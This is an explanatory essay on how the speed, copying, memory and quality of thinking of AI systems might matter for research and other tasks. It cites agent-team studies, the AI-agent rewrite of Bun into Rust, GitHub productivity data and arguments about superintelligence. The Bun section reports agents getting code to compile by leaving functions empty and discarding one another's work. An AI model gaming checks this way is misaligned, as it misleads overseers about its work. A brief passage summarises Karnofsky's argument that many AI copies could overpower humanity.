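Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, illustrate the value of speed and numbers by imagining an AI company with fewer researchers and much less time than today's companies, but the same total computing. For example, it might have half a billion chips for one week, while a normal company has 10 million for a year. To automated researchers who think 50 times faster than people, the normal company's year would feel like 50 years with 200,000 chips.

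Most people would expect the slow company to make far less progress on algorithms, because its staff would have only a week to plan experiments, run them and learn from the results. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects this should also expect the automated company to make far more progress than the normal one.

This is a good reply to the claim that computing alone sets the pace of AI research. But slowing researchers down can delay research much more than speeding them up accelerates it. If f is 0.2, researchers who think 50 times slower take 40 times as long, while those who think 50 times faster finish only 4.6 times sooner. The slow company also has a handicap that the automated one doesn't, because having 50 times as many chips doesn't let it train a network 50 times faster. The thought experiment supports a real gain from faster researchers, but it doesn't show that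 the gain would be as large as the slow company's loss.

### When teams of agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave each team about the same total computing budget as a single agent. In some teams, the members worked separately and a program joined their answers. Other teams had a coordinator, discussed the task as equals, or did both.

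| Task | Single agent's score | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Work at a command line | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

The last two columns show changes relative to the single agent's score. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

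The financial questions divided well among several agents. One agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. Tasks in Minecraft, a building game, did not divide well. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A team with a coordinator split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Their discussion used up tokens they needed for planning.

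Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, since there was less left to gain. The office tasks show that this is only a rough rule. If it holds for better models, teams will help only on tasks harder than today's.

The fixed computing budget makes these results less relevant to a company that has spare chips or can buy more. A team of four had to share the computing that one agent would otherwise have used. Some comparisons are also small, with only 20 tasks each for software and the command line. Kim and colleagues built a formula from the data that identified the best design in 87% of held-out cases but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. Their results also provide little evidence about teams of thousands of agents.

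### Copies that make the same mistakes

Extra copies add less if they tend to be wrong together. Suppose N copies each estimate a number, and the team takes the average. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the average is as accurate as that of this many fully independent estimates:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between copies, ρ, is 0, ten thousand copies count as ten thousand independent ones, but if ρ is 0.1, they count as only about ten. A million copies would still count as about ten, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

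Errors are highly correlated even between different models. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of many language models on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Copies of a single model, given the same information, would presumably make the same errors even more often.

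Checking can catch some shared errors. In the study by Kim and colleagues, coordination failures caused about four times as much extra work in teams of separate agents as in teams with a coordinator. The effect on results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. A coordinator with the same weights as the other agents may share their blind spots, so an outside check, such as a program that runs the code, is safer.

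### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that had such a check. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. He estimated that this would take a small team of engineers a year. AI agents did it in 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows.

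Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the code but not the writer's reasoning, so they were less likely to repeat the writer's assumptions.

At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate they could have matched the original's line count in seven hours, so hardly any of the 11 days went into typing. The first complete version did not work, and the agents had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. They then worked through a test suite with about a million checks, and in two days reduced failing test files from 972 to 23.

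The agents also had trouble coordinating. Minutes after the full translation began, they were hiding and discarding one another's unfinished work with version-control commands. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four separate copies of the code. Later, some agents got code to compile by leaving functions empty, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

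Sumner reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own installation. However, Sumner works at Anthropic, and the estimate of a year of human work is his own guess. Translation is also unusually well suited to copies, because they have an old program that specifies what the new one should do and tests that can detect most failures, which a team designing a new product would lack.

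### From writing code to releasing software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happens in more ordinary work. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that do whole assignments alone. Developers who used all of them changed their output as follows:

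| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think people became the bottleneck, since somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version of their model shows what this means:

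output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of AI-written code and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are only for illustration. If human effort stays the same, doubling A raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

The researchers also found that the number of new apps generally rose across four large app marketplaces, but people did not use new apps more in total during the first three months after launch. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and developers who adopt AI may differ from others in ways that matching can't correct for.

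These results fit well with the Bun project. Bun's tests did much of the checking that people do elsewhere, so a huge amount of code could become a finished program. A machine that could reliably review its own work would also remove part of the bottleneck for ordinary software, but customers would have no more time than before to try new apps.

### Rival rankings

Sotala argued in a 2012 survey of digital advantages that which ones matter most depends on how fast hardware grows and how easily minds can be modified. Fast hardware growth favours speed and copying, while easy modification favours better algorithms and new mental abilities. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Editing networks precisely is still difficult, so Sotala's argument now favours speed and copying.

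Hinton considers sharing especially important. It raises λ because copies that pool what they learn don't have to teach one another. Sharing should help most when experience is varied and hard to get, as in surgery, and least when a problem requires one good idea.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could be dangerous because of their numbers, even if they were no smarter than people. He estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If λ were 0.5, 300 million copies would do the work of only about 17,000. That loss would be smaller for the activities Karnofsky had in mind, such as earning money and breaking into computers, because copies can largely do them separately.

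Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 10% of productivity growth to private research and development, and 50% to investment in more capital per worker. If those estimates are right, much of the benefit from running millions of copies of a superintelligent system could come from ordinary jobs outside research.

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise speed and quality. They see no reason why human brains should be close to the best possible thinkers, and they expect a better thinker to need less evidence. As an extreme example, Yudkowsky claimed in a 2008 essay, *That Alien Message*, that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of video. Confirming the theory would be much harder. Three frames could not distinguish it from Newton's theory, because the two make almost identical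 predictions about an apple.

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind think collectives of AI systems could surpass human organisations even if no single system became much smarter than a person. A human chief executive must rely on layers of managers, while an AI one might talk to every employee directly. Present systems would struggle with this, because if 100,000 employees each sent a 500-token report, the reports would fill 50 context windows of a million tokens each day. The team also notes that human groups benefit from diversity, and calls it an open question whether near-identical copies of an AI can gain as much. So far, groups of AI agents have benefited mostly from working in parallel and less from true specialisation.

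These writers disagree partly because they ask different questions. Hinton compares digital systems with brains, Karnofsky asks what would be enough to overpower humanity, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask how capable a mind could eventually become. Someone could accept Karnofsky's argument about danger and still expect quality of thinking to matter most for science.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any of these advantages would produce runaway growth. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that large increases in computing have often brought only modest improvements. For example, the range of useful weather forecasts has grown by about one day per decade, while the computers used to make them have become many times faster.

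Research on computer chips has become much harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the usual rate of progress takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But they argue that a company could run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Training that many people takes years. Their argument is convincing for work that consists of thinking, but less so for work that needs laboratories, since running more copies doesn't provide more of them.

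A small gain on a scale can also have large effects. In chess, the Elo rating system gives a player who is D points ahead an expected score of:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score of 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. If each tenfold increase in computing added 200 points, returns would diminish, since each step would need ten times as much computing as the last. But four steps would be enough to win almost every game. Diminishing returns are therefore a stronger argument against explosive progress than against a decisive advantage over a rival. In weather forecasting, where there is no opponent to beat, they limit the results directly.

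Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, questions whether "smarter than humans" means anything. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he describes intelligence as many different abilities. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, but that doesn't make it smarter than people. He also expects trade-offs between abilities that would prevent any mind from being best at everything.

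Kelly is right that a single number can leave out a lot about intelligence, and current AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others. But superintelligence doesn't require a single scale, because a system could use different specialised parts for different tasks. Kelly's other criticism is harder to answer. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing, and points out that researchers also need experiments on living things. In the speed formula, the share of time spent waiting for such experiments is f.

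### Limits on any intelligence

Some of the limits that Genewein and colleagues list are so remote that they hardly matter. Bremermann's limit, for instance, allows a kilogram of matter to process about 10⁵⁰ bits a second, far more than any brain or computer can. The time and energy needed to build and move things are a much more immediate constraint.

Greater speed also helps little with some problems, because the work grows too quickly as the problem gets larger. If a search has to check every combination of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so a machine 10,000 times faster could handle only 13 more choices in the same time. A good approximation can often make such a search unnecessary.

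Logic also limits what a superintelligence could do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can identify every program that runs forever, which is one reason no computer can run AIXI. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. These theorems rule out a perfect general method, but a superintelligence could still settle a great many particular cases, as people do. The theorems don't prevent it from doing much better than people.

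Limits on prediction are more likely to matter in practice. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors grow quickly. If forecast errors doubled every two days, measurements 1,000 times more precise would extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days. The real gain would be smaller. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz calculated that errors at small scales grow fastest, which might limit detailed forecasts to two or three weeks however good the measurements. Economies and elections are also hard to predict because people react to the predictions. A superintelligence might avoid some of these limits by controlling events instead of predicting them, as a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather.

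### Theorems, laboratories and negotiations

How the advantages rank depends on the task. No experiment has compared all of them, so the following order is a judgment based on the formulas and cases above:

| Task | Most useful | Second | Third | Least useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem within reach of known methods | Speed | Copies | Quality | Memory |
| Laboratory biology | Quality | Memory | Copies | Speed |
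| A single negotiation with a person | Quality | Memory | Speed | Copies |

Proving theorems involves almost no waiting, so f is close to zero and thinking faster shortens the work almost proportionally. Copies can explore different approaches, and a program can check their proofs. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 50,000 give a 99% chance. Better judgment that doubled the chance per attempt would help only about as much as doubling the number of copies. Companies can buy copies more easily than speed, which is why OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem used 10,000 agents.

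If proving a theorem requires a concept that the system can't form, each attempt may have practically no chance of success, and running more copies won't help. In such cases, quality of thinking matters most.

In laboratory biology, speed is the least important advantage. Suppose a study of ageing in mice takes two years of waiting and six months of thinking, so that f is 0.8. Even infinitely fast thought would make the study only 1.25 times as fast. A scientist with better judgment might realize that the question can be answered with an existing dataset, or choose a measurement that gives a clear result in two months. A large memory helps a scientist connect scattered findings before anyone starts an experiment. Copies help if the laboratory can expand with them, since 100 teams could test 100 drugs at once, but copies that share one incubator would spend most of their time waiting to use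 it.

Negotiation depends on what the other side knows and wants. Suppose a seller will accept no less than £90,000 for a machine, and a buyer will pay no more than £100,000. If those limits are fixed and price is the only issue, even a perfect negotiator can gain at most £10,000 for the buyer. But a negotiator who discovers that the seller urgently needs storage space might offer to collect the machine early for a lower price, which benefits both. This takes an understanding of people and a good memory for details. Extra copies of the system could look for alternative sellers, but they add little to the conversation.

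Speed may matter more in written exchanges than the table suggests. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. But faster replies soon stop helping, because a person needs over a minute to read a 300-word message and a company may need weeks to approve a contract.

The ranking changes again when one system handles thousands of negotiations. The ability to run many copies then becomes the most useful advantage, because each copy can deal with a different supplier and all of them can share what they learn about prices and tactics. If the suppliers also use AI systems, negotiations go faster because most of the waiting disappears, but speed gives neither side an advantage unless one is faster than the other.
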